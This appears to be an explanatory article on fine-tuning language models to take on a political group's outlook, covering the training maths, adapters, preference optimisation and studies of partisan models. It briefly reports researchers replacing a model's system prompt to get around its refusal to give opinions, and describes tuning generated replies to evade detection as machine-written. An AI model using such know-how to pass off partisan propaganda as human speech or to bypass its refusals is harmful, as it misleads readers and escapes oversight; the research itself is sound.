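# Fine-tuning language models to take on the outlook of a political group or community

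## What it means to give a language model a group's outlook

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, then train it again to behave as an assistant. Anyone with access to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, can continue the training on a smaller dataset they choose. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before fine-tuning is called the starting model. If the dataset consists of a political forum's posts, a party's speeches or a population's survey answers, the fine-tuned model tends to answer much as people in that group would. It is harder to establish how closely, and in what respects, the model resembles them.

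### How a group's text changes the answers

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training scores those probabilities against what people actually wrote. The score, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token. For a text of N tokens:

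loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The less probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss, and a token predicted with certainty adds nothing. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this on the next batch of text.

Fine-tuning can apply the same loss to the group's writing. Suppose that members of a conservative forum often write "Medicare for All would be a disaster", and that the starting model gives "disaster" a probability of 0.05 after the first six words. That token contributes about 3.0 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If fine-tuning raises the probability to 0.40, the contribution falls to about 0.9, and other endings become less likely because probabilities add up to one. Nobody has to write down what the group believes,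 because its opinions are among the typical continuations that fine-tuning makes more probable. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the group's favourite insults and spelling habits in the same way.

The loss also depends on how often the group says each thing. If 70 percent of the forum's sentences end in "disaster" and 30 percent in "mistake", the model minimizes its average loss on that word, at 0.61, by giving the two endings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Giving "disaster" a probability of 0.99 would more than double the loss. In principle, this training teaches a model to make each statement as often as the group does. Because every sentence counts equally, a member who posts a hundred times a day has far more influence than one who posts weekly, and silent members have none.

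Some of the outlook that fine-tuning brings out is probably already in the model. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, before and after its assistant training. The earlier version continued the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, with free enterprise and limited government. It continued "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of the civil-liberties organisation, writing as "we". The assistant version described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. Tam concluded that the assistant training had left the model's partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output. If that holds for other models, fine-tuning on partisan text may work more by restoring this connection than by teaching the model something new.

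### Prompts, weights and activations

A model's persona is the character its answers express, including its views and manner. The easiest way to set a persona is with a persona prompt, an instruction in the model's input to speak as a certain kind of person, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Companies and researchers often put this instruction in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation and is not normally visible to users of a commercial chatbot. *Political Plasticity* (2026), for example, describes a system prompt that assigned models the role of a political consultant with a left or right position.

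Such prompts can strongly affect a model's answers, but not always in the intended direction. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research by Bućan and colleagues in which the persona in the system prompt determined the answer regardless of the model. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), every model moved in the intended direction when prompted to adopt a right-authoritarian outlook, but results for a left-libertarian one were mixed. For example, the economic answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, moved to the right under the left-libertarian prompt.

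Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that a persona prompt invokes whatever concept of the group the model formed in its original training, including stereotypes. Fine-tuning on text by the group's members instead adds new evidence about them to the model's weights. This requires access to the weights and computing power, although training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, reduces the computing power needed. The fine-tuned model adopts the persona without being instructed to, and a user cannot remove it by editing the prompt.

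Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and intervenes while the model is running. At each layer of its computation, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a direction, to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. One can find v by recording hidden states on two contrasting sets of responses and subtracting one set's average from the other's, as *VIAS* (2026) describes.

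In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam looked for a partisan direction in the hidden states of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The difference between the parties' average hidden states separated them poorly, correctly ranking a random pair of Republican and Democratic tweets about 72 percent of the time. A classifier trained on the same hidden states reached 94.5 percent, so Tam used its direction to steer the model. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive coverage for every American. When steered right, it continued with "a nightmare for taxpayers" and an apparently invented quotation from a real Republican congressman. The control was imperfect, since on "Packing the Supreme Court would be", steering left produced a warning about a "grave threat" to democracy and steering right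 ended in a defence of a thirteen-member court.

### The lean a model already has

All of these methods start with a model that already has a default lean, which is the political tendency of its answers when nobody has asked it to adopt a persona. Researchers usually measure this lean with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion. Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement, and their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

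Most models fall in the left-libertarian quadrant on this test. Sakhawat and colleagues, cited in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, placed 25 of 26 models there. The exact coordinates are less reliable, because *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that a single pass through the questionnaire gives an unreliable estimate. Results also vary by language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models in 14 languages and reports that answers in English were the most left-libertarian.

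Measuring the effect of fine-tuning means comparing the model's answers with the starting model's answers to the same questions, because the starting model already has a political lean. A model that gives left-wing answers after training on a left-wing forum may have given most of them before. A model fine-tuned on a conservative forum usually starts further from the forum's views, and may adopt them only partly.

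### Voice, proportions and conduct

"Reflecting a group" can mean at least three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

A model has a group's voice when it sounds like the group's members, as the Heritage Foundation completion above does. It uses their vocabulary, raises their grievances and makes their typical arguments. Readers can judge voice from a single paragraph, which makes it easy to demonstrate but also easy to overrate, since a fluent caricature may pass as accurate.

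A model can reflect a group by giving each answer in the same proportion as the group does. If 70 percent of the group support a policy, the model gives the supporting answer about 70 percent of the time over many samples. A model that gives that answer every time reflects only the majority. Williams and colleagues measure the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the group's on each survey question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average over the questions. They argue that this is a weak test. A model could match the support for each of two policies and still miss that the people who favour one mostly oppose the other.

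Whether fine-tuning or persona prompting looks better can depend on whether a test scores each answer separately or measures which answers go together. One comparison used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and collected 500 answers to each question from every model. It compared OpinionGPT, a collection of adapters that its developers trained on Reddit forums where Germans, conservatives, women and other groups answer questions, with a general model given persona prompts for the same ten groups. The fine-tuned models came closer to the human answers on individual questions. The persona prompts were marginally better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither method matched the human pattern.

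Conduct is acting as a member would throughout a conversation. A committed member of a group defends a position when someone objects, concedes some points but not others, and brings up what the group cares about without being asked. A model might start in character but return to the assistant's default behaviour after several replies. A single-turn test cannot detect this because it asks each question in a fresh conversation and scores only that answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which used such tests on seven chatbots, acknowledges that its design does not fully capture behaviour in long conversations.

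Brookings asked Arya, a chatbot that its maker presents as conservative, each question three times, and the answers differed on 42.5 percent of the questions. This variation looks like a defect if the model is meant to be a single conservative character, but some variation is desirable if it is meant to simulate a population, because members of real groups disagree.

### Who wants such models

Survey researchers want cheap substitutes for human respondents, for instance to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews. They need a model to reproduce how many people in the group give each answer and how answers to different questions correlate. It matters little to them whether the model sounds like a member of the group.

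Someone who wants to understand political opponents needs a model with both voice and conduct, one that argues the other side's case in that side's own terms and does not give in at the first objection. But people may build the opponent they already imagine. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, described a chatbot that users of the message board 4chan made and named "Antifa Patty". It played a young liberal as the far right sees one, a TikTok-obsessed vegan who called most prompts racist or capitalist. Fine-tuning on text written by liberals would at least start from better evidence.

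Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report a study in which a brief conversation with a trained chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as a traditional television advertisement. That result does not show that a persuader needs to take on the audience's outlook. A political campaign might still want to rehearse its messages on simulated voters, who would need to represent different outlooks in the right proportions and resist persuasion realistically.

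Some communities find that a general model serves them poorly. Studies reviewed by Williams and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to Western values than to others, with further disparities by education, religion and income. A community can train its own model instead, which is now technically fairly easy. IrregularChat, an online community, fine-tuned Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 4,178 examples from its wiki, discussions and documents. It trained only added weights, equal to less than 1 percent of the total. The community wanted the model to learn shared knowledge rather than a political outlook, but the procedure for either would be much the same.

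Propagandists may need the least from such a model, because a post has to pass as a group member's for only a few lines, and imitating the group's voice may be enough for that. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) note in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* that researchers have documented extremists using AI models to generate propaganda and adapt it to local audiences.

### Chatbots with a marketed character

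Some companies advertise their chatbot's political character. Elon Musk has promoted Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" AI, and Gab, a social network with a far-right following, says that it built Arya on Christian values and conservative principles. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 40 percent of Grok's answers and 50 percent of Arya's contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, 3 percent of Arya's answers were exclusively right-leaning. Other tests of Arya had different results. In the autumn of 2025, Brookings found it the most conservative of seven chatbots on both axes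 of the Political Compass Test. Analysts working with Dukić and colleagues posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, in conversations of up to ten prompts, and rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses high-risk. Gab may have changed the model between tests, but the tests also measured different things, and a model could be conservative on one measure and not on another. Brookings made the chatbot choose among fixed options, the Post looked at which side's arguments an answer contained, and the analysts rated responses over several turns to users who already held or were approaching extreme views.

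Outsiders can rarely tell what produces the political lean a model is marketed with. Grok moved to the right in mid-2025, and Brookings thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause. The New York Times tested whether system prompts could explain the shift by running Grok with the successive prompts that xAI had used. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, the prompts in use by 11 July 2025 moved the answers rightward on more than half of 41 questions, while a version for businesses without those prompts answered much more neutrally. This test is better evidence than an inference from the answers alone, and it suggests that the prompts caused the shift, though xAI may have altered the weights as well.

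The Times could run that experiment because it had the old prompts; xAI has published changes to them, as Willison (2025) noted. Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, says there is no public information on how Gab trained, fine-tuned or moderated its AI. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that chatbots' explanations of themselves sound factual but offer only clues about their data and training. Evidence about fine-tuning itself therefore has to come mainly from experiments in which researchers train an open model themselves and can ask it the same questions before and after training.

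## Training on what a community writes

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on text that a group's members have already written, without adding survey questions or ratings. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, trained one model on Democrats' tweets and another on Republicans' tweets. They then checked whether the models' output about politicians and social groups differed the way the parties' voters differ. They started with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, but researchers still recommend the method. EBanks and Jain (2026), in *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, propose using it to map partisan worldviews by state, metropolitan area or congressional district.

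### From tweets to a stance score

Jiang and colleagues inferred which party the Twitter users in their sample supported from the accounts each person followed. They began with about 1.07 million active American users and a list of 930 politicians, 473 Democrats and 457 Republicans. They labeled a user a Democrat if the user followed at least six of the Democrats and none of the Republicans, and a Republican if the user followed at least two of the Republicans and none of the Democrats. This produced 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, and left 76 percent of the sample without a label.

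The thresholds differ because Jiang and colleagues wanted the two groups to match the balance of parties on Twitter, which they gave as 69 percent Democratic and 26 percent Republican. Those figures come from Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020), which reports them only for the most active tenth of American tweeters. The mistake may matter little, since the sample consisted of active users anyway, but the threshold for counting as a Republican is still lower for a reason unrelated to commitment.

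Jiang and colleagues used tweets that the labelled users had posted between 1 January 2019 and 10 April 2020. After dropping tweets of fewer than ten tokens, they had about 4.7 million from Republicans, and they drew the same number at random from the Democrats' 7.6 million. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.4 percent as the next word after "Dr. Fauci is a", while the Republican model gave it 2.1 percent, less than "liar" (3.0) or "joke" (2.7).

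To get a score for the whole group, they generated 1,000 continuations of a prompt such as "Nancy Pelosi is the" from each model and kept the first line of each. A sentiment classifier, a separate model trained to recognise the tone of tweets, scored every continuation as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive). The group's stance is the mean of these scores:

stance = (number positive − number negative) / total number

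Suppose, with invented counts, that the Republican model's continuations about Pelosi are 150 positive, 250 neutral and 600 negative. The Republican stance is (150 − 600) / 1,000 = −0.45. If the Democratic model produces 380 positive, 370 neutral and 250 negative continuations, the Democratic stance is 0.13. The method predicts that Democrats like Pelosi more because their score is higher. However, tone is a proxy for opinion. A continuation like "Nancy Pelosi is the target of disgusting lies" sounds negative, but a person who wrote it would probably be a supporter.

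### Thirty comparisons

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models could predict which party's respondents gave a public figure or group the higher average rating in a survey. The correct answers came from an April 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic project, in which 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as feminists and big business, from 0 to 100. With the prompt "X is the" (or "X are the"), the models were right 97.3 percent of the time, averaged over five runs.

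Fine-tuning scored 97.3 percent, or about 29 of the 30 items, which is roughly one more than a much simpler method that scored 93.3 percent. The simpler method searched each side's tweets for the item's name, using only the surname for politicians, and averaged the sentiment of the real tweets it found. Answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70 percent, because Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items.

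Even that small lead depended on the set-up. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the sentiment classifier with one based on a word list, fine-tuning and keyword search tied at 93.3 percent. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Given only the item's name, the fine-tuned models scored 84.7 percent. Jiang and colleagues compared four wordings on the same 30 items and reported the best as their main result, so that result is probably slightly too high. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model that they did not fine-tune, reached 93.3 percent with its best wording when the prompt began with "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican equivalent.

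The test also doesn't measure how much each party likes an item. Republicans in the survey gave Anthony Fauci an average of 58, which is mildly favourable and hard to reconcile with "liar" and "joke". Both fine-tuned models rated Andrew Yang highly, but the survey's Democrats ranked him only 11th of the 16 public figures. The test counts neither discrepancy as an error, because Democrats rated both men higher than Republicans did. A model with a nearly perfect score would therefore have given a researcher the wrong answer about how popular Yang was among Democrats.

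This design needed a separate model for each side. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on both sides' tweets together and prompted them to answer as a Democrat or as a Republican. These models scored between 38 and 55 percent, below the 70 percent for always answering "Democrats". Jiang and colleagues suspect that the two sides' sentiments cancelled out. The tweets also had no party labels, so the training did not connect the words "As a Democrat" with what Democrats had tweeted.

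### Copied tweets

Jiang and colleagues found that about 65 percent of the tweets the Republican model generated from the "X is the" prompts, and 70 percent of the Democratic model's, were already in the training data. Some of these matches must be stock phrases that many people would write independently, but training for ten epochs may also have led the models to memorise tweets. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, counted a 20-token passage as memorised if a model reproduced it exactly when given the 12 to 20 tokens before it. In models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before performance on unseen text had peaked. Their datasets had at most 5,000 examples, so the rates may be quite different for millions of tweets.

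A model that copies tweets can still produce accurate stance scores. If it repeats real tweets roughly in proportion to how often people wrote such things, averaging its output is much like averaging a sample of the tweets. Keyword search also averages a sample of the tweets, which may be why the two methods scored so similarly. The training tweets also covered all 30 items, so the high score is weak evidence that the models had learned a worldview that would extend to subjects the group had never discussed.

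A model could still have an advantage over keyword search where tweets are scarce, because it can draw on related wording. Only 28 Democratic and 21 Republican tweets contained the exact phrase "Hispanic people". But scarcity does not explain keyword search's two errors, on "illegal immigrants" and "big business", since there were hundreds of tweets about each from both sides. Copying is a more serious defect if the model is meant to hold a conversation, and it may also expose the people whose tweets the model repeats. Jiang and colleagues recommend training for fewer epochs and not always picking the most likely next token.

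Some newer evidence suggests that training on posts brings a model's answers closer to people's opinions. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports results on SimBench, a benchmark that compares models' answers with human ones, before and after fine-tuning on social media data. Scores rose on average. The exception was Minitaur, which had scored well before fine-tuning and showed a negligible or slightly negative effect. The benefit of such data may shrink as starting models improve, though one exception is weak evidence for this.

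### Speeches in the European Parliament

Parliamentary speeches are longer and more carefully argued than tweets, and the speaker's party is known. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, collected 87,221 speeches that members of the European Parliament gave between 2009 and 2023, using machine translation where no English version existed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 13B, an assistant model that Meta released in 2023, separately on the speeches of each of five party groups, training only a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each group. Because the original model was trained to answer questions, they presented each speech as the answer to "What is your opinion on" followed by the title of the debate.

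Chalkidis and Brandl tested the models on a questionnaire that political scientists published to help voters choose a party in the 2019 European election. It has 22 statements, on subjects such as immigration, green taxes and the euro, with five options from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The starting model refused to give an opinion on any of them. They got around this by replacing its standard system prompt with three more permissive ones and combining the results.

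They present the results in charts of seven policy themes, without an overall accuracy figure. The models for the Greens and for Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, came close to the groups' real positions. The model for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) clearly deviated from its group's positions, and the one for the Socialists and Democrats was slightly less favourable to the EU than the group is. The amount of text does not explain this pattern, since the EPP had 25,455 speeches and the Greens only 6,398.

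Chalkidis and Brandl think the reason is that the EPP and the Socialists are "big tent" groups whose members disagree among themselves. An earlier part of their study partly supports this. They showed the starting model national parties' explanations of their positions and asked it to infer which option each party had chosen. It was right 91 percent of the time for parties in the Green group and 59 percent for parties in the EPP. When the two researchers annotated German parties' positions by hand, they also did better on the Greens (90 percent) than on the CDU, an EPP member (75 percent). The far right fits the explanation less neatly, because the fine-tuned model matched the group well even though the starting model inferred its parties' answers correctly only 56 percent of the time.

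The fine-tuned models also often chose one option and then gave reasons for the opposite view, so Chalkidis and Brandl read and scored the reasons as well. For the United Left, the reasons closely matched the group's real positions, but the chosen options did not. The multiple-choice answers alone would therefore have made the training look less effective for that group. Scoring the reasons required judgement, however, and Chalkidis and Brandl acknowledge that their own view of politics may have influenced it.

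*ParliaBench* (2025) fine-tuned newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on parliamentary speech, with the speaker's party and political orientation included in the input of each training example. The training data therefore links labels to opinions, unlike the tweets Jiang and colleagues pooled, and one model can represent several parties.

### Replies on Reddit

In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of a Reddit comment and a user's reply to it. Unlike a dataset of separate tweets or speeches, these pairs include what each person was responding to. They came from 16 subreddits (Reddit forums), including r/trump, r/europe and r/flatearth, with 1,502 popular posts from each. The starting model was Llama 2 Chat 7B, again fine-tuned with LoRA.

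They compared the starting model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without a persona prompt. The prompt told the model that it was a Reddit user reading a certain post in a certain subreddit and asked for an engaging, thought-provoking reply. All four versions replied to 48 comments that were not in the training data. For ten of these comments, 16 people rated the four generated replies and the original human one, without knowing which was which.

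On a five-point credibility scale, the fine-tuned model's replies with the prompt scored 3.87 and the human replies scored 3.71. The starting model with the prompt wrote the most provocative replies, which scored 4.03 for provocativeness, but this may only mean that it followed the prompt's instruction to be thought-provoking. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 38.7 to 30.2. The fine-tuned model was therefore about as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones.

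Pazzaglia and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model can seem more credible than real users. The evidence is thin, because a gap of 0.16 points on ten comments, with no margin of error, could easily be chance. The paper also describes the training inconsistently, giving three epochs in one place and two in another, and different learning rates. The training data mixed subreddits with opposing politics, so the model may have learned how people argue on Reddit without acquiring the outlook of any one group. Pazzaglia and colleagues treat a rise in "sentiment alignment" from 65.4 to 78.9 percent as a sign of ideological consistency, but two replies can be equally angry and take opposite sides.

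Human raters may be a poor test of realism. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used nine open models to generate replies for users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell them from real ones. Even after the researchers tuned the set-up, the classifier was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding ten of a user's earlier replies to the prompt made nearly all models' output harder to detect, as did adding relevant older posts. Fine-tuning the models as well helped mainly those with assistant training, and made some of the others easier to detect.

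The replies that were hardest for the classifier to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the user had actually said. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is identical. Most of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, though the one large model in the comparison was no more human-like. If this trade-off holds for current models, a persona that sounds more like a community's members may be a worse guide to what they would say.

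### Whose writing the model learns from

Anyone who trains a model on a community's text has to decide who belongs to the community. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this decision matters by dividing the same Reddit users into communities in five ways. They used 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about urban well-being. For each grouping, they trained an adapter for Granite 4.1-3B, a small IBM model, on the ten largest communities and named the community in the system prompt.

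Two of their measures conflict. The first is how well a classifier can tell which of the ten communities a generated comment is supposed to come from. Guessing would score about 0.1. The second, MAUVE, is a statistical measure of how closely generated text as a whole resembles real text. Higher scores are better on both.

| Basis for grouping users | Recognisable community | Similarity to real text |
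|---|---|---|
| Subreddit where the user is most active | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Overlap in the subreddits people use | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Overlap combined with similar writing | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Who replies to whom | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Similar writing | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The rankings are exact opposites. The classifier uses word frequencies, so subreddits may be the easiest communities to recognise only because each has its own topic. These forums were not political, and a political community might behave differently. Still, a researcher who picks the grouping with the most recognisable output could get the least natural text.

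The rule in CommunityLM selects people who follow politics closely and follow only one side, and such people are unusual. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) tracked 1.4 million users and 2,624 accounts of national politicians, pundits and news outlets. They found that 59.6 percent of the users followed none of these accounts and only 23 percent followed three or more. Following across party lines was also fairly common. According to Pew Research Center, 18 percent of Democrats on Twitter followed at least one account associated with Donald Trump. Because the rule excludes anyone who follows a politician from the other side, it removes many of the people with mixed views.

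Among those who remain, the heaviest posters contribute most of the text. In the ten months that Pew studied, which overlap with the CommunityLM training period, 10 percent of users wrote 92 percent of all tweets by American adults, and the median user posted once a month. Researchers could reduce the influence of heavy posters by capping the number of tweets per person. Democrats on Twitter were also more liberal than the rest of their party. Some 60 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 43 percent of other Democrats, while Republicans on and off Twitter were about equally conservative. A model trained on Democrats' tweets is therefore likely to be further left than Democratic voters, but there is less reason to expect the Republican model to be further right than Republican voters.

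*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses national election surveys to show that people who feel warmest towards their own party and coldest towards the other post most often about politics. A model trained on partisan tweets may therefore learn hostility along with opinions.

In the same surveys, when responses are weighted by how often people posted, Democrats led Republicans on Twitter by about 45 percentage points in 2020, but Republicans had a small lead by 2024. The CommunityLM data ends in April 2020, so a researcher who applied the same rules to posts from 2024 would be sampling a different set of partisans as well as later opinions.

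## Training on partisan question-and-answer pairs

Most people use a chat model by asking it questions, but political posts rarely answer questions. Assistant training teaches the model to write answers in conversations with a fixed format, which marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Fine-tuning on raw posts makes the model better at continuing posts, so it may still answer a question about taxes in the usual chat format much as it did before.

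Researchers therefore usually put a question in front of each example. The loss is the same as for plain text, except that it covers only the answer's tokens, which the model predicts with the question as context. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) tried both kinds of data in *PoliTune*. Raw posts moved a model across the Political Compass Test inefficiently, and similar posts worked better when each followed a question. Chalkidis and Brandl had done something similar with their parliamentary speeches.

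### Training a small adapter

Most of these experiments leave the original weights alone. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices, and full fine-tuning may change every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a new task requires is simple enough to write as the product of two much thinner matrices. Their low-rank adapter (LoRA) replaces a matrix W with

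W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The researcher chooses a small rank r, and the constant α sets how much the adapter contributes. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly like the starting model. Training then adjusts A and B while W stays fixed.

A low-rank adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and 8 as an example of the adapter's rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while its rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many.

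The rank also limits what the adapter can do. A condenses the 4,096 numbers that enter the matrix into 8, and B expands those 8 into a correction to the output, so the correction can depend on only eight features of the input. Eight may be enough for a worldview if the model already represents partisan differences internally, as Tam's experiments suggest, because the adapter may then only need to make the model use them.

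Adapters are also easy to store and swap, which is useful for anyone who wants models of several groups. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 354 gigabytes as one shared model plus 100 adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as separate models. An operator can subtract one party's adapter and add another's, or permanently merge an adapter into the weights so that the model runs no slower than the original.

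### Preferred and rejected answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses only answers that the model should imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses triplets: a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and compares the model in training with it:

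log-ratio of an answer = log(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the reference model)

A positive log-ratio means that training has made the answer more likely. The loss for one triplet is

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin is the difference in log-ratios multiplied by β, a number the researcher sets.

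Suppose the question is whether to raise the minimum wage. The preferred answer opposes a rise and the rejected answer supports it. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely as before. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss falls to −log 0.622 = 0.474.

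Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is larger for triplets that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Its size is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.378 in the example and 0.622 for a triplet with a margin of −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

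A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. At β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, so there would be little pressure to move further. The role of β comes from the problem that Rafailov and colleagues set out to solve, which was to maximise a reward for good answers, minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. They showed that the best model for any reward satisfies

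reward = β × log-ratio + a term that depends only on the question

DPO assumes that a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in rewards). The term that depends only on the question is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The DPO loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the recorded preference.

DPO is better suited to simulating a single committed partisan than a group whose members disagree. Imitation pushes the model towards the proportions of answers in its data, whereas DPO can exaggerate them. If every triplet marks the same side's answer as preferred, DPO can always lower the loss by widening the margin, and the ideal model never gives the other answer. Recording the group's disagreement in the triplets wouldn't fix this. Suppose 70 percent of them mark answer X as preferred to answer Y, and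 30 percent mark the reverse. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which at β = 0.1 means a difference of 8.5 between the log-ratios. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would in theory give X 99.98 percent of the time when it gave either.

### What the rejected answer adds

One of the triplets in PoliTune asks for an analysis of President Biden's policies. The preferred and rejected answers share their first 17 words and first differ where one has "devastating consequences" and the other has "positive consequences". Imitation training counts all 17 shared words in the loss, although they carry no political position. In DPO, the shared words add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel, so the loss depends only on the first differing word and what follows.

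What the model learns also depends on the rejected answer. Rejecting an answer from the other side teaches it which side to take, while rejecting a noncommittal one teaches it to take a side at all. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) used both kinds in *Digital Pantheon* to train party agents for simulated coalition talks. They did this after a first stage of imitation because they expected imitation alone to leave the model tending towards neutral answers.

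It also makes sense to keep some imitation, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 therefore give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training and probability has shifted to text that nobody chose.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct comparison. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to answer as a member of a named party, using about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament wrote to explain their positions on a voting-advice website. They used ORPO, which adds a term contrasting the preferred and rejected answers to the ordinary imitation loss and needs no reference model. The rejected answer was a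 comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate from a different party.

Imitation training scored 0.38 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to real text, and imitation with contrast scored 0.64. A different model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.49 with a few example comments in its prompt. Human judges preferred the contrast-trained model's comments in around 60 percent of comparisons. It tended to win comparisons decided on accuracy but won only 44 percent of those decided on nuance, perhaps because contrast training emphasizes differences between parties.

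This supports training on contrasting answers in general more than it supports DPO in particular. Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO but dropped it after informally checking its output. They didn't tune the settings of any method, so part of the gap between imitation and ORPO may come from settings that happened to suit one method better.

### PoliTune

Agiza and colleagues studied how easily someone could give an open model a political leaning. For the right, they used posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, and for the left, posts from subreddits that an existing research collection classed as Democratic. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated each post from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no political content, a 1 meant the post expressed the opposing ideology, a 2 meant it expressed the intended one, and a 3 meant it did so strongly and explicitly.

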